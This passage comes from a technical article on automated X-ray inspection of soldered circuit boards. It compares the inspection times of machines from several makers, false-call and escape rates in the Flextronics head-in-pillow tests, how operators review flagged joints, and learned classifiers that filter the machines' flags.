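| D and E | 95% | 51% | 410 s | 206 s |

Inspection time did not fall in proportion to the number of pins inspected. The machine still inspected a little over half the pins on each of boards C and D, but the time fell by 74% for C and 50% for D. The likely reason is that the machine saves imaging time only when it can skip a whole field, or a whole layer of one, since the 5DX scans each layer separately. Leaving out a resistor next to a BGA saves almost no time.

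A machine that runs for 85% of a 22-hour day tests about 164 boards at 410 seconds per board, or about 327 at 206 seconds. Flextronics planned to restore the full program for any board whose yield at the electrical tests dropped by several percentage points, but had not needed to by the time of the study. The engineers still recommended full X-ray coverage for new products.

These machines are old, and even the shortest time in the table is 80 seconds. But the figures come from a user running the machines in production, and they cover nearly complete and partial inspection of the same products. No maker's figure for a newer machine offers both.

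### How Omron halved the time per board

The most detailed account of a faster machine comes from its maker. According to Shichiro, Omron's VT-X700 took about 70 seconds to inspect a board for an automotive customer whose line allowed 37 seconds. Many buyers therefore used the machine offline to inspect samples.

The VT-X700 lost much of that time by stopping for every view. A product notice in Circuits Assembly gives a maximum of 128 views per field. At that maximum, a 30-millisecond pause at each stop would add almost 4 seconds per field. The stops also shook the machine so hard that Omron had to keep the X-ray source fixed, which forced the detector to follow a wider circle.

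The VT-X750 saved time by replacing stop-and-go movement with continuous movement and by using smaller circles. At the same speed along the path, a circle with 60% of the former radius takes 40% less time. Under Omron's standard conditions for double-sided boards, the acquisition time per field fell from 7.7 seconds to 3.2. The time for the customer's board fell from about 70 seconds to 35, just inside the limit.

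At 3.2 seconds each, 35 seconds leaves room for only about ten fields, even if everything else took no time at all. The actual number was probably smaller. If both machines imaged the same number of fields and spent the same time on everything else, then

70 = other time + 7.7 × fields

35 = other time + 3.2 × fields

Subtracting one from the other gives 35 = 4.5 × fields, so the board had about eight fields and the other steps took about 10 seconds. The estimate is rough because the times per field are for standard conditions and may not be exact for this board. It explains why acquisition became 2.4 times as fast but the whole inspection only twice as fast.

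If each of the eight fields were 30 mm wide, together they would cover a square only about 85 mm on a side. Shichiro calls the inspection full-surface but gives neither the board size nor the resolution, so the board may have been small, the fields large, or both.

Omron's first VT-X750s still stopped between fields and needed time to accelerate before each circle and brake after it. Shichiro's *High-speed Inspection Technology by Continuous Movement between Fields of View* describes how the next version, the VT-X750-V3, changes speed while travelling to the next field so that it enters the circle at the right speed. It can also start the circle at whichever angle makes the move quickest. On eight fields from a customer's board, the time spent circling fell by about 30% and the time moving between fields by about 40%.

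Faster circling leaves less time to collect X-rays for each picture. AEI, a trade magazine, reports that the new version also has a camera twice as sensitive as the conventional type.

Omron says the V3 is 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor. That fits the savings in circling and moving, but a whole board would gain less because loading and alignment take as long as before. In the 35-second example, cutting the acquisition time by 30% brings the total to about 28 seconds, or slightly less with the quicker moves included. According to Shichiro, customers increasingly ask for about 30 seconds or less for a board of around 200 by 200 mm, so this would be fast enough for them.

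Shorter imaging also reduces the radiation dose to a board's chips, because at a given X-ray output the dose is proportional to the time they spend in the beam.

### Moving detectors, extra chambers and second lanes

Other makers have tried to get rid of the stops. In EPP Europe's *What are AXI systems capable of in 2022?*, GÖPEL's product manager Andreas Türk says that a machine with a flat-panel detector takes 3 to 5 seconds to acquire a 3D field with eight slanted views, and that most of this time is spent starting and stopping the axes. Türk was promoting a rival design, but his explanation agrees with Omron's experience.

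GÖPEL's X Line 3D uses several narrow line detectors, which record the board from different directions as the board and detectors move relative to each other. The machine scans without stopping at each field, so the imaging time depends mainly on the area and the scanning speed, as in aPriori's formula.

The X Line also has three chambers, so while it images one board, it can load the next and finish processing the previous one. Suppose loading takes 5 seconds, imaging 20, and processing and unloading 10. A machine that does these one after another releases a board every 35 seconds. With three chambers, the interval between boards depends on the slowest step, which here is imaging, plus the time to move boards between chambers. GÖPEL electronic gives a handling time of under 4 seconds, so a board would come out about every 24 seconds, although each board spends longer inside the machine.

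SMT007 Magazine (2018) reports that the X Line at the electronics manufacturer Limtronik took an average of 26 seconds for a full 3D inspection of one panel. The panel measured 216 by 164 mm and held four boards, each with several BGAs. That is 6.5 seconds per board, or about 14 cm² per second. The figure is one of the more useful ones published because the article gives the panel size and names the user, though it omits the resolution.

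The Malaysian maker ViTrox advertises 1.85 seconds for a full field of view. It also sells a dual-lane option that loads and scans two boards at once, which it says raises throughput by up to 45 to 50%. If the gain comes from loading one board while the machine scans another, it can reach 50% only when handling takes at least a third of the original cycle. For example, a board that takes 20 seconds to scan and 10 to handle would go from 30 seconds to 20. If scanning took five minutes, saving the same 10 seconds would make little difference. Large boards may not fit in dual-lane mode, since the V810Ai S3 limits them to a width of 206 mm, about half its single-lane limit.

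Nordson's current inline machines have a mode in which both the detector and the board move. Nordson's *Automated X-ray Inspection* describes this mode as twice as fast as the company's ordinary planar CT, with a larger field of view. Nordson does not give the time in seconds, so the comparison is useful mainly to people who own the slower version.

GÖPEL has gone back to flat-panel detectors with the Multi Line AXI, which GÖPEL electronic (2026) announced in September with imaging "in less than 2 seconds" at 8 µm voxels. Like Omron's machines, it takes its images in motion, which removes Türk's main objection to flat panels.

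The announcement does not give the field size, but GÖPEL electronic's *Inline X-ray inspection* lists a 6.7-megapixel detector. If the reconstructed field is as large as the detector's view, it is about 21 mm square at 8 µm. Limtronik's panel would then need 88 fields, or almost three minutes at 2 seconds each. At 16 µm it would need 24 fields and 48 seconds. The new machine could therefore be slower than the old one on that panel, even at less than 2 seconds per field. More probably, the two figures are for images of very different quality.

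### A large board

Large boards are slow to inspect because they need many fields, and loading and alignment add little to the total time. A 500 by 500 mm board, which fits in the VT-X750, has an area of 250,000 mm². If the machine has to image all of it in fields 30 mm wide, each covering 900 mm², it needs about 278 fields. At 3.2 seconds per field, that takes about 15 minutes.

| What the machine images | Fields | Time per field | Imaging time |
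|---|---|---|---|
| Whole board, 30 mm fields | 278 | 3.2 s | 14 min 50 s |
| Whole board, 30 mm fields, 30% faster | 278 | 2.2 s | 10 min 12 s |
| Whole board, 60 mm fields | 70 | 3.2 s | 3 min 44 s |
| Ten packages 55 mm wide, 30 mm fields | 40 | 3.2 s | 2 min 8 s |

Doubling the field width saves far more time than speeding up the machine and brings the total under four minutes. It also lowers the resolution, because the same 3,000-pixel detector then produces 20 µm voxels instead of 10 µm. Real times would be somewhat longer than those in the table because the fields have to fit together in whole rows. With 60 mm fields, the board needs a nine-by-nine grid of 81 fields, which takes a little over four minutes.

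Imaging only the large packages is faster still and keeps the finer resolution. It works when the hidden joints are concentrated in a few places and cameras can check the rest. Optical inspection is much quicker per area. Omron's *VT-S1080-V3/VT-S1040-V3/VT-Z600-V3*, a brochure for its optical machines, gives a top speed of 6,700 mm² per second, compared with about 280 mm² per second for the X-ray machine in the first row of the table. At the optical machines' top speed, one side of the large board takes 37 seconds.

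Whether 15 minutes is too long depends on the takt time. A line that produced one of these boards every 37 seconds would need 25 X-ray machines in parallel. But a factory that builds 70 of them in a 22-hour day has a takt time of almost 19 minutes, so one machine would be enough, even if it were idle for 15% of the day.

### Why advertised times are hard to compare

Most published speeds leave out something that the formula needs.

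| Machine | Published time | What the machine imaged | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omron VT-X750, first version | 35 s | One automotive board, size not given | Not given |
| Omron VT-X750, current brochure | Around 20 s, without loading | Both sides of an "M size" board with two large BGAs | Not given |
| GÖPEL X Line 3D | 26 s | Panel of 216 × 164 mm | Not given |
| GÖPEL Multi Line AXI | Under 2 s | Apparently one field, size not given | 8 µm |
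| ViTrox | 1.85 s | One field, size not given | Somewhere from 2 to 30 µm |

A time per field means little without the size of the field. ViTrox's figure of 1.85 seconds appears to be for the machine described in its *V810Ai QX1*, which has the same finest resolution and maximum viewing angle. That machine's resolution settings include 4 µm and 30 µm. With the same number of pixels, a field at 30 µm covers 56 times as much board area as one at 4 µm, so 1.85 seconds could be very fast or fairly ordinary, depending on the setting.

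Times for whole boards are a better measure, but they still depend on the size of the board. Omron's *VT-X750 In-line Full Inspection System* gives the 20-second figure for an "M size" board without defining the term. In Shichiro's earlier paper, "M size" means 250 by 250 mm, which is about 56% more area than the roughly 200 by 200 mm it means in the later one.

The brochure also shows a 160 by 240 mm board. To image the whole board in 20 seconds at about 2.2 seconds per field, the machine would need fields at least 65 mm wide. On a detector 3,000 pixels across, fields that wide give voxels of about 22 µm, toward the coarse end of the machine's range. Imaging the whole board at 10 µm should therefore take much longer.

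Scanning speeds can also be misleading because they leave out the rest of the cycle. Evertiq, a trade news site, reports that an earlier X-Line does full 3D imaging at 40 cm² per second. At that speed, the 216 by 164 mm panel would take 9 seconds to scan, but its reported inspection time is 26 seconds. Handling accounts for up to 4 seconds of the difference. The rest may come from a slower configuration, a finer resolution or image processing.

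A 2D inspection can take longer per unit of area than a 3D inspection, although it needs far fewer views. GÖPEL electronic's *Increased Inspection Speed and new Soft Stop Option for Inline X-ray System* gives 23.5 seconds for a full 2D inspection of a board measuring 211 by 136 mm, which is slightly slower for its area than the 3D inspection at Limtronik. The machines or settings must have differed in some way that the published figures do not show.

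ViTrox describes its dual-lane option in one place as raising throughput by up to 50% and in another as giving a cycle time up to 50% faster. These claims differ if "50% faster" means half the cycle time, because that would double throughput, while a 50% rise in throughput shortens the cycle time by only a third.

Some figures are optimistic or wrong. Omron's notice in Circuits Assembly advertised the VT-X700 at 5 seconds per field, but an Omron engineer later gave 7.7 seconds under standard conditions. An article in I-Connect007 gives the VT-X750's time as less than 4 milliseconds per field, which must be a mistake for 4 seconds.

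Buyers can avoid most of these problems by timing their own board. Omron, for example, lets companies test samples at its centre in Stuttgart (Bergmeier, 2025, *Omron high-speed AXI and precise 3D CT imaging*). The result is useful only if the machine runs at the resolution and coverage the factory will use in production and timing continues until the next board comes out.

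## False calls and missed defects

A machine that is fast enough for the line can still make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a good joint (a false call) or pass a bad one (an escape). After a false call, someone has to look at a joint that needs no repair. After an escape, the bad joint goes on to the electrical tests, which may also miss it. A factory can easily reduce either mistake by accepting more of the other, but reducing both requires better measurements.

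### How to count the mistakes

false-call rate (ppm) = false calls / joints inspected × 1,000,000

escape rate (%) = missed defects / all defects × 100

The false-call rate is a share of all joints inspected, while the escape rate is a share of only the bad joints. Suppose a machine inspects a million joints, 327 of them bad. If it makes 500 false calls and misses 33 bad joints, its false-call rate is 500 ppm, or 0.05%, and its escape rate is about 10%. It makes about 15 times as many false calls as escapes, even though its escape rate is much higher.

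Definitions also vary a little. In 2002, Mendez, Shirley and Verma, who worked for two contract manufacturers and the machine maker Teradyne, presented *Continuous Improvement Strategies for Automated X-ray Inspection*, which divides false calls by the number of good joints instead of all joints. This makes almost no difference on a normal production board, where nearly all joints are good. The paper also generally leaves defects that X-rays cannot detect out of the escape rate. That matters more, because a machine can then miss every fine crack and still have an escape rate of zero.

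False-call rates also depend on whether they are calculated per joint, per component or per board. Mendez and colleagues reproduce the inspection record of one board with 7,777 joints. The machine raised 14 flags on 12 joints across 10 components. An operator found too little solder on one of the joints and judged the other 11 good. The false-call rate is therefore 1,414 ppm per joint. Nine of the ten flagged components were fine, but the board as a whole was not a false call because it had a defect.

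A low false-call rate per joint can still stop most boards. At 500 ppm, a board with 2,500 joints gets 1.25 false calls on average, and if they occur at random, 71% of boards get at least one. At 4,000 ppm, the average is ten, and nearly every board gets at least one.

Escape rates also depend on the unit counted. In the trials where Agilent's machine found 90% of defects, Oresjo counted at most one defect per component. If a package had 30 bad balls and the machine flagged only one, the defect counted as caught, although 97% of the bad joints escaped. Counting this way is reasonable when the factory has to replace the whole package anyway, but the result isn't comparable with an escape rate per joint.

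Some vendors advertise false-call rates without stating what they are a percentage of. ViTrox claims a false-call rate below 15% for software that sorts real flags from false ones. This is probably a percentage of flagged joints, because 15% of all joints would be 150,000 ppm.

### Setting a limit

The machine detects bad joints indirectly, by measuring each joint and flagging it if a measurement falls outside a limit the programmer has set. Jessen's *AXI Conquers Hidden Joint Defects* describes Agilent's laminography machine, whose software measures a joint's diameter and thickness from its grey levels. An open BGA joint tends to be wider at the middle of the ball than its nearest neighbours, so the software compares each ball with those around it.

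Comparing a solder joint with its neighbours cancels out anything that affects them all equally, such as a slightly darker image. It works less well when the neighbours are defective too, which can easily happen with head-in-pillow when a package warps.

Good joints also vary in width, and some of them are wider than some of the open ones. Suppose the software gives each ball a score for how far it differs from its neighbours. Good joints average 0 and open joints average 3, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The machine flags every score above the limit:

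| Limit | Good joints flagged | Open joints missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 ppm | 16% |
| 3 | 1,350 ppm | 50% |
| 4 | 32 ppm | 84% |

No limit in the table keeps both false calls and missed defects acceptably low. If a sharper image raised the average score of open joints to 6, a limit of 3 would still flag 1,350 ppm of good joints but miss only about 0.1% of open ones.

Mendez and colleagues distinguish two causes of false calls. Either the measurement does not separate good joints from bad ones, or it does but the programmer has set the limit in the wrong place. They consider a badly placed limit the most common cause among new users, and it is much easier to fix because the factory already has the necessary data.

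A programmer can also get rid of false calls by switching a test off. Jessen describes a board with column grid arrays, packages that stand on solder columns instead of balls. The columns cast so much shadow in the X-ray image that the manufacturer did not check them for solder bridges. It left the bridge test on for a second type of board, and in eight days the machine found 330 bridges between columns, all of them real. The first board may have had bridges too, but the X-ray machine could not have reported them.

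### The 2013 head-in-pillow study

Chan, Brown and colleagues, from companies including Alcatel-Lucent, Ericsson and Flextronics, observed that the industry had worked mostly on preventing head-in-pillow and had invested little in measuring how well X-ray machines detect it. The most detailed published test comes from Flextronics, a user of the machines. In 2013, Castellanos, Gutierrez and colleagues ran the same two boards through four types of machine, as described in *Head in Pillow X-ray Inspection at Flextronics*.

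The two boards each had a BGA with 1,017 balls, for a total of 2,034 joints. The engineers first examined the joints with an offline 2D X-ray machine, tilting its detector 55 to 68 degrees and rotating it all the way around each suspect joint. They found 45 defects on one board and two on the other. All were head-in-pillow joints except one, a crack 9 µm wide.

One of the four inline machine types used laminography and the other three used tomosynthesis. The paper does not name the makers, but a chart of results for the machine listed below as B is labelled V810, the name of a ViTrox series.

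| Machine | Site | Defects missed, of 47 | Escape rate | False calls | False-call rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography | 1 | 46 | 98% | 0 | 0 ppm |
| Laminography | 2 | 28 | 60% | 12 | 5,900 ppm |
| Laminography | 3 | 24 | 51% | 13 | 6,391 ppm |
| Tomosynthesis A | 1 | 16 | 34% | 3 | 1,475 ppm |
| Tomosynthesis B | 1 | 13 | 28% | 9 | 4,425 ppm |
| Tomosynthesis B | 2 | 7 | 15% | 12 | 5,900 ppm |
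| Tomosynthesis B | 3 | 5 | 11% | 7 | 3,441 ppm |
| Tomosynthesis B | 4 | 8 | 17% | 12 | 5,900 ppm |
| Tomosynthesis C | 2 | 2 | 4% | 4 | 1,967 ppm |
| Tomosynthesis C | 3 | 2 | 4% | 1 | 492 ppm |
| Tomosynthesis C | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4 | 1,967 ppm |

The laminography machine's worst result is largely due to its settings. Site 1 used the default limits and had no false calls, but found only one of 47 defects. Sites 2 and 3 tightened the limits and found about half. All three tomosynthesis machines still missed fewer defects than the laminography machine did at its best.

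On the board with 45 defects, site 2 tried several limits on the laminography machine. The machine gave each joint one outlier score at the pad and another at the middle of the ball, and flagged joints that scored too low at the pad or too high at the middle. Tightening the limits from −3 and 3 to −2.5 and 2 raised the number of defects found from 18 to 29, and the number of false calls from 7 to 17. With the same figure for both limits, the results were:

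| Limits | Defects missed, of 45 | False calls | False-call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 45 | 0 | 0 ppm |
| ±4 | 41 | 1 | 983 ppm |
| ±3.5 | 39 | 2 | 1,967 ppm |
| ±3 | 27 | 7 | 6,883 ppm |
| ±2.5 | 18 | 15 | 14,749 ppm |

Castellanos and colleagues usually advise against running a program with more than 3,000 ppm of false calls, especially on high-volume products. The tightest limit in this table that meets their advice is ±3.5, and at that limit the machine missed 39 of the 45 defects. The machine could find most of the defects, but only at a higher false-call rate than the company would normally accept in production.

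The engineers reduced errors without a trade-off by setting separate limits for each pad size. The BGA's outer pads were 0.53 mm wide and its inner pads 0.48 mm, but the original program judged them all by the same limits, which caused some of the overlap between good and bad joints. With separate limits, the laminography machine missed 15 defects instead of 27, with the same seven false calls. Machine C made one false call instead of four and still missed one defect.

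The results for machine C are probably better than a production line could expect. The engineers knew where the defects were when they set the limits, and they used different limits for the two boards, which came from different factories and had slightly different amounts of solder. At site 2, machine C flagged joints with less than 0.144 mm² of solder at the pad on one board and 0.129 mm² on the second. Measurements of individual joints show that with the lower limit on both boards, the machine would have missed at least eight defects instead of two. With the higher limit on both, it would have flagged at least 19 good joints on the second board instead of one.

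The sample is also small. Two misses out of 47 defects are compatible with a true escape rate between about 0.5% and 15%. That range assumes the defects are independent, but 45 bad balls under one package are not. With only 2,034 joints, each false call adds 492 ppm to the false-call rate.

The laminography machine does better when defects are counted by package instead of by joint. At site 2 it missed 28 of the 47 bad joints, but it flagged at least one real defect on each board, so both packages would have gone for repair. This is less reassuring for the second board, which had only two bad balls, and the machine caught one of them.

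Castellanos and colleagues also report a smaller test on boards that customers had returned, with eight defects among about 495 joints. The laminography machine and machine B each missed three defects and made three false calls. Machine C missed one defect and made no false calls.

### The crack that every machine missed

None of the inline machines flagged the 9 µm crack at any site. The engineers had seen it with the offline machine, and a CT scan confirmed it.

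The cracked joint had a normal shape, so limits on these measurements tight enough to catch it would also have flagged a large share of the good joints. At site 2, machine C measured 0.195 mm² of solder at the joint's pad, more than at any other defective joint on the board and well above the 0.144 mm² limit. Machine B flagged outlier scores above 2.2, but it gave the joint scores of 0.3 and −0.15 at two sites.

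### The same board, tested nine times

When measurements vary between runs, joints near the limit can pass in one run and fail in another. Castellanos and colleagues had three operators test both boards three times each on the same laminography machine, with the program and limits unchanged. The machine found 18 to 20 of the 47 defects in each run, but made 16 to 23 false calls (about 7,900 to 11,300 ppm).

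The engineers also calculated, as a percentage, how much each type of measurement varied between runs and operators. The figure for ball diameter was under 30% on all the machines, and under 10% at mid-ball on some. For most of the outlier scores and solder areas, which the machines used to find head-in-pillow defects, it was around 30%, which the engineers considered borderline.

Outlier scores are less repeatable than diameter measurements because they depend on small differences between balls. Suppose a machine measures the diameter of a 500 µm ball with an error of 5 µm, or 1%. The error in the difference between two such balls is about 7 µm. If an unfused ball is only 20 µm wider than its neighbour, that error is 35% of the difference.

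A repeatable measurement can still be wrong. Ooi, Khaw and colleagues, in *AXI Applications with BTC and Connectors in Flextronics*, compared void sizes measured on two inline machines with those from an offline X-ray machine. For two of the three pads, the void sizes from both inline machines ranked in nearly the same order as those from the offline one, with correlations above 0.9. But the slopes of the fitted lines were 1.3 to 1.4 for one machine and 0.7 to 0.8 for the other, where 1 would mean agreement. The customer did not allow voids above 25%, so a void near that size could pass on one machine and fail on the other. After a week of work with the machines' makers, the slopes on two test boards were close to 1, except for one machine on one board, which was still at 0.6.

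Mendez and colleagues recommend catching such changes by regularly running a "gold board", a complex production board with known natural defects, on every machine with the same program. If the results change, the machine is at fault, not the soldering.

### Connectors and stacked packages

Other joint defects can be much easier to judge than head-in-pillow. Ooi and colleagues studied 240-pin memory connectors on two boards with 21 open joints. The software flagged a joint if the ratio of solder thickness at its centre to thickness at its heel exceeded a set limit. With the limit at 105%, the machine missed six of the 21 defects and made three false calls. At 95%, it missed none but made 28 false calls, which the researchers attributed to small voids.

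A second machine showed a similar trade-off when the number of images changed but the limit stayed the same. It missed no defects and made about 13 false calls with 12 images, but missed two defects and made one false call with eight.

After further tuning, both machines found all 21 defects with a false-call rate of 1,446 ppm. The authors saw a clear difference between the images of good and bad joints, whereas Castellanos and colleagues saw no such difference for head-in-pillow defects. But finding all 21 defects is compatible with a true escape rate of up to about 13%, and the engineers had tuned the program on the same defects.

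Stacked packages, in which one chip package is mounted on top of another, are harder to inspect because they have several layers of solder balls at different heights. *Characterization of Solder Defects in Package on Packages with AXI Systems* (Feng, Geiger and colleagues, 2015) describes Flextronics' progress with them. In 2013, its machines found at best 85% of open and head-in-pillow joints in the bottom layer, with over 14,000 ppm of false calls, and about half of such joints in the top layer, with over 30,000 ppm. A year later, after new software and work on the limits, two tomosynthesis machines missed an average of 4 to 8% of defects on three-layer packages, still with over 20,000 ppm of false calls.

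A later test used a machine with planar CT on the top layer of one such package, which had 216 joints, 27 of them bad. The software computed the solder volume near the bottom and top of each ball and flagged the joint if the ratio between the two volumes was too high.

| Limit on the volume ratio | Defects missed, of 27 | False calls | False-call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 8 | 1 | 4,630 ppm |
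| 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 18,519 ppm |
| 1.20 | 1 | 10 | 46,296 ppm |
| 1.16 | 0 | 25 | 115,741 ppm |

Finding the last defect would have caused 21 more false calls, because its ratio of 1.16 was close to the layer's average of 1.13.

On the same joints, one tomosynthesis machine missed one defect and made six false calls, and the other missed two and made ten. Feng and colleagues call the CT result significantly better. However, one of them worked for Saki America, part of an inspection-machine maker. The difference between CT's four false calls and the first tomosynthesis machine's six, on a single package, could also easily be chance.

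Some of the false calls may have been correct. The authors treated the offline 2D machine's results as the correct answer, but the CT image of one joint that the 2D machine had passed showed an imperfect connection. Three of the CT machine's four false calls had ratios between 1.246 and 1.252, almost exactly at the limit. Whether calls on such borderline joints count as errors depends on which machine provides the reference.

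A rate of 18,519 ppm also sounds worse than it is, since it means four false calls on one package. If the rest of the board has 5,000 joints and a false-call rate of 500 ppm, the whole board averages about 6.5 false calls, or 1,250 ppm. A whole-board average can therefore hide a high false-call rate on one package.

### False-call rates in production

The Flextronics tests used a few boards with unusually many defects. The largest set of figures from everyday production is older and comes from Mendez and colleagues, who report false-call rates for over 225,000 boards from a contract manufacturer with several laminography machines. Programmers there regularly reviewed which components caused the most false calls and adjusted the limits. Over six months, the average rate fell from nearly 6,000 ppm to 2,500. On one board type with 20,744 joints, the rate fell from 1,800 ppm over the first 50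 boards to 600 over the last 50, or from about 37 false calls per board to 12.

From this experience, the authors suggested benchmarks that rate factories below 1,000 ppm as the best, or below 500 ppm for high-volume products, and those above 4,000 ppm as beginners. New products and small batches tend to have higher rates because programmers have fewer boards to learn from.

In *Adding AXI to a PCBA Test Process*, Groome, who worked for Teradyne, gives false-call rates of 2,000 to 10,000 ppm for laminography and "almost always below 500" for Teradyne's own tomosynthesis machine. Of the eight tomosynthesis results in the 2013 Flextronics study, only one was below 500 ppm, and by a small margin. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Flextronics had set its machines to catch head-in-pillow defects on a single package, while Groome's figure covers all the joints on a board.

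Escape rates in production are much harder to measure. Mendez and colleagues point out that later tests overlap only partly with X-ray inspection, so nobody may ever notice a missed joint with too little solder. When a later test finds a bad joint, the damage may have happened after the X-ray step. Their benchmark for the best factories is an escape rate below 5%, but it includes only the escapes that a factory can find.

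Factories are biased towards loosening their machines' limits because false calls fall the same day, while any extra missed defects may not come to light for months, if ever. The figures for the 225,000 boards do not include rates of missed defects, so some of the fall in false calls may have come from looser limits that also let more defects through.

Mendez and colleagues suggest a direct check for missed defects. The factory prints solder paste on a bare board and melts it without mounting any components, so almost every pad looks like an open joint and the machine should flag them all. The check does not work for BGAs, whose joints are the main reason for using X-rays.

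Recent measurements from users are scarce. False calls are clearly still a problem, since the test company Datest (2026) advertised a webinar in March on reducing them, with the head of Viscom as speaker. The announcement gives no false-call rates.

### How many flags are real

Even a low false-call rate can produce more false flags than real ones, because good joints vastly outnumber bad ones. If a fraction p of joints are bad, the machine detects a fraction d of them, and it flags a fraction f of the good joints, then

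share of flags that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

At 327 defects per million opportunities, the average in Oresjo's 2007 study, a machine that detects 90% of defects flags about 294 bad joints per million inspected. With a false-call rate of 500 ppm, it also flags about 500 good joints, so about 37% of the flags are real defects. With a rate of 4,000 ppm, it flags about 4,000 good joints, and only about 7% of the flags are real defects.

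| Defect rate | Real flags at 500 ppm false calls | Real flags at 4,000 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 DPMO | 8% | 1% |
| 327 DPMO | 37% | 7% |
| 1,000 DPMO | 64% | 18% |

At a given false-call rate, a smaller share of flags are real when a factory solders better. Better detection raises that share only slightly. With 327 DPMO and 500 ppm false calls, raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase it from 37% to 40%. For half the flags to be real at 90% detection, the factory would have to cut false calls to 294 ppm, or to 45 ppm if its defect rate were 50 DPMO.

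The example is only approximate because it mixes a defect rate per joint with a detection rate per component. The figure of 327 leaves out missed defects. If it covers 90% of the total, the shares of flags that are real would be about 40% and 8%, not very different from those in the example. Borderline joints have a larger effect, because the share of real flags depends on whether the 245 per million in Oresjo's study count as real defects, false calls or neither.

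Pfab, Eichler and colleagues (2024) published 132 days of optical inspection records for flagged boards in *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production*. Pfab and Rothering (2025) analysed these data for Siemens in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* and found that about 99% of the flags were false calls. Cameras and X-ray machines make different mistakes, so this figure cannot be applied directly to X-ray inspection, but the share of false calls is calculated the same way for both. Pfab and Rothering also found groups of similar measurements that appeared only during certain periods, so a limit that suits one month's boards may suit another month's less well.

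The same arithmetic explains why tests on specially chosen boards look so good. At site 3 in the Flextronics study, machine C flagged 45 bad joints and one good one, so 98% of its flags were real. Opens made up 13% of the defects in Oresjo's study, or about 42 per million joints. At that rate of opens, with the same escape and false-call rates, machine C would flag about 40 bad joints and 492 good ones per million, and about 8% of its flags would be real.

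Tightening a limit also adds more false calls for each extra defect found when defects are rare. On a board with 45 bad joints out of 1,017, site 2 tightened a limit on the laminography machine and found 11 more defects, with ten more false calls. In a million joints with 42 bad ones, the same change would find about ten more defects and make about 10,000 more false calls.

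## Checking what the machine flags

Many of the flags are false, so each flagged board goes to a repair station, where an operator looks at the X-ray images of each flagged joint and decides whether it is bad. The operator sends bad joints for repair, and a board with only false flags goes on to the next test.

### The operator's decision

An operator who passes a bad joint lets through a defect that the machine had caught. Repairing a good joint wastes work and can weaken the product, because repaired joints are often the first to fail, according to Mendez and colleagues. They recommend giving operators a library of images of good and bad joints of every type. They would also test operators at least once a year on joints whose condition is known, and accept mistakes only on borderline cases.

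If the inline machine's images are unclear, a flag can be checked on a second machine. In the stacked-package tests that I-Connect007 describes, the planar CT machine flagged two pins that both looked defective, but images from an offline 2D machine showed that only one was. Checking every flag this way would take too long, so operators judge most of them from the inline machine's images alone.

That judgement gets worse when nearly every flag is false. Mendez and colleagues warn that with ten or more false flags for each real one, operators may quickly lose confidence in the machine, assume that most flagged images are false calls, and so pass real defects. A machine with 4,000 ppm of false calls, on a line with 327 defects per million joints, produces about 14 false flags for each real one.

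Siemens' *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield* describes a more extreme case, with cameras instead of X-rays. At the company's plant in Rastatt, Germany, the optical machines flagged 40% of boards, and 97.5% of those flags were false. For every 1,000 boards, operators therefore had to check 400 to find ten with a real defect. The plant's head of process and technology says this causes "alarm fatigue", which makes operators more likely to approve a faulty board.

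Mendez and colleagues tested 95 operators. Each reviewed 6,000 images from 28 boards, with 1,423 real defects among them. Eighty percent of the operators passed at least one real defect on at least half of their boards.

This sounds worse than it is because each board had about 51 real defects on average. An operator who wrongly passed only 1.4% of them would still let at least one through on about half the boards. The paper reports no comparison group with fewer false flags, so we can't tell how many of the operators' mistakes the false flags caused.

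Neither Mendez and colleagues nor Siemens gives a measured review time per flag, although this time determines how many operators a line needs. Suppose each flag takes five seconds to review. A board with 2,500 joints and a false-call rate of 4,000 ppm has ten false flags, which take 50 seconds. On a line that produces a board every 35 seconds, one operator could not keep up. At 500 ppm, the same board would need about six seconds of review.

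### A classifier after the machine

Some factories put a learned classifier between the machine and the operator. This program, trained on past flags and the operators' verdicts on them, scores how likely each newly flagged joint is to be bad. Flags that score below a threshold never reach the operator, and the rest go to the repair station as before.

If the classifier clears a share c of the false calls and wrongly clears a share m of the real defects, then

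remaining false calls = (1 − c) × old false calls

combined detection rate = (1 − m) × old detection rate

The classifier can only lower the detection rate, because it doesn't check the joints that the machine passed. If the machine detects 90% of defects and the classifier wrongly passes 10% of those, the combined detection rate is 81%, and the share of defects missed rises from 10% to 19%. With a better machine, the same classifier increases the share missed by a larger factor. If the machine detects 98% of defects, the share missed rises from 2% to about 12%.

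A classifier that wrongly clears 10% of the real defects that the machine flags can still improve the final result if it makes the operators more careful. Suppose operators wrongly pass 15% of the real defects they check when there are many false flags, but only 4% once the classifier removes most of those flags. Without the classifier, 85% of the defects that the machine caught go to repair. With it, 0.90 × 0.96, or about 86%, go to repair. But if the operators missed only 5% without the classifier, adding it would make the result worse however careful they became, because at most 90% of the defects would go to repair.

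### Results on factory X-ray images

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers on 518,292 solder joints that X-ray machines in production had flagged. Specialists had checked them all and found only about 15% defective. The joints were pins soldered through holes in the board, not BGA balls.

Each joint came with one to six image layers, usually four. Neural networks normally need inputs of the same size, so the researchers added blank layers to bring every joint up to six. The machine also supplied a box marking each joint's position, but some boxes were too narrow or had shifted to one side, which cut off part of the joint. To correct for this, the researchers tried cropping a square with sides 1.5 times the longer side of the box. They also tried cropping a larger patch that included neighbouring joints, with an extra layer marking the original box so that the network could identify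 which joint to judge.

The researchers then tested the networks on types of board that had not appeared in training. The best network cleared 66.51% of the good joints at a recall of 90%, meaning that it also wrongly cleared 10% of the real defects. At a recall of 95%, it cleared only about 41% of the good joints.

The journal version, *Deep learning based solder joint defect detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), improved these figures to 73.29% and about 45%. The test set had 206,800 good joints and 33,177 bad ones, so at 90% recall the classifier would spare the specialists about 152,000 false calls and miss about 3,300 defects.

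Applied to a million joints with 327 defects, on a machine that detects 90% of them and makes 500 false calls, these results would give:

| Classifier | False calls left | Combined detection rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 90% | 37% |
| 2020 version, 90% recall | 167 | 81% | 61% |
| 2022 version, 90% recall | 134 | 81% | 66% |
| 2022 version, 95% recall | 273 | 86% | 51% |

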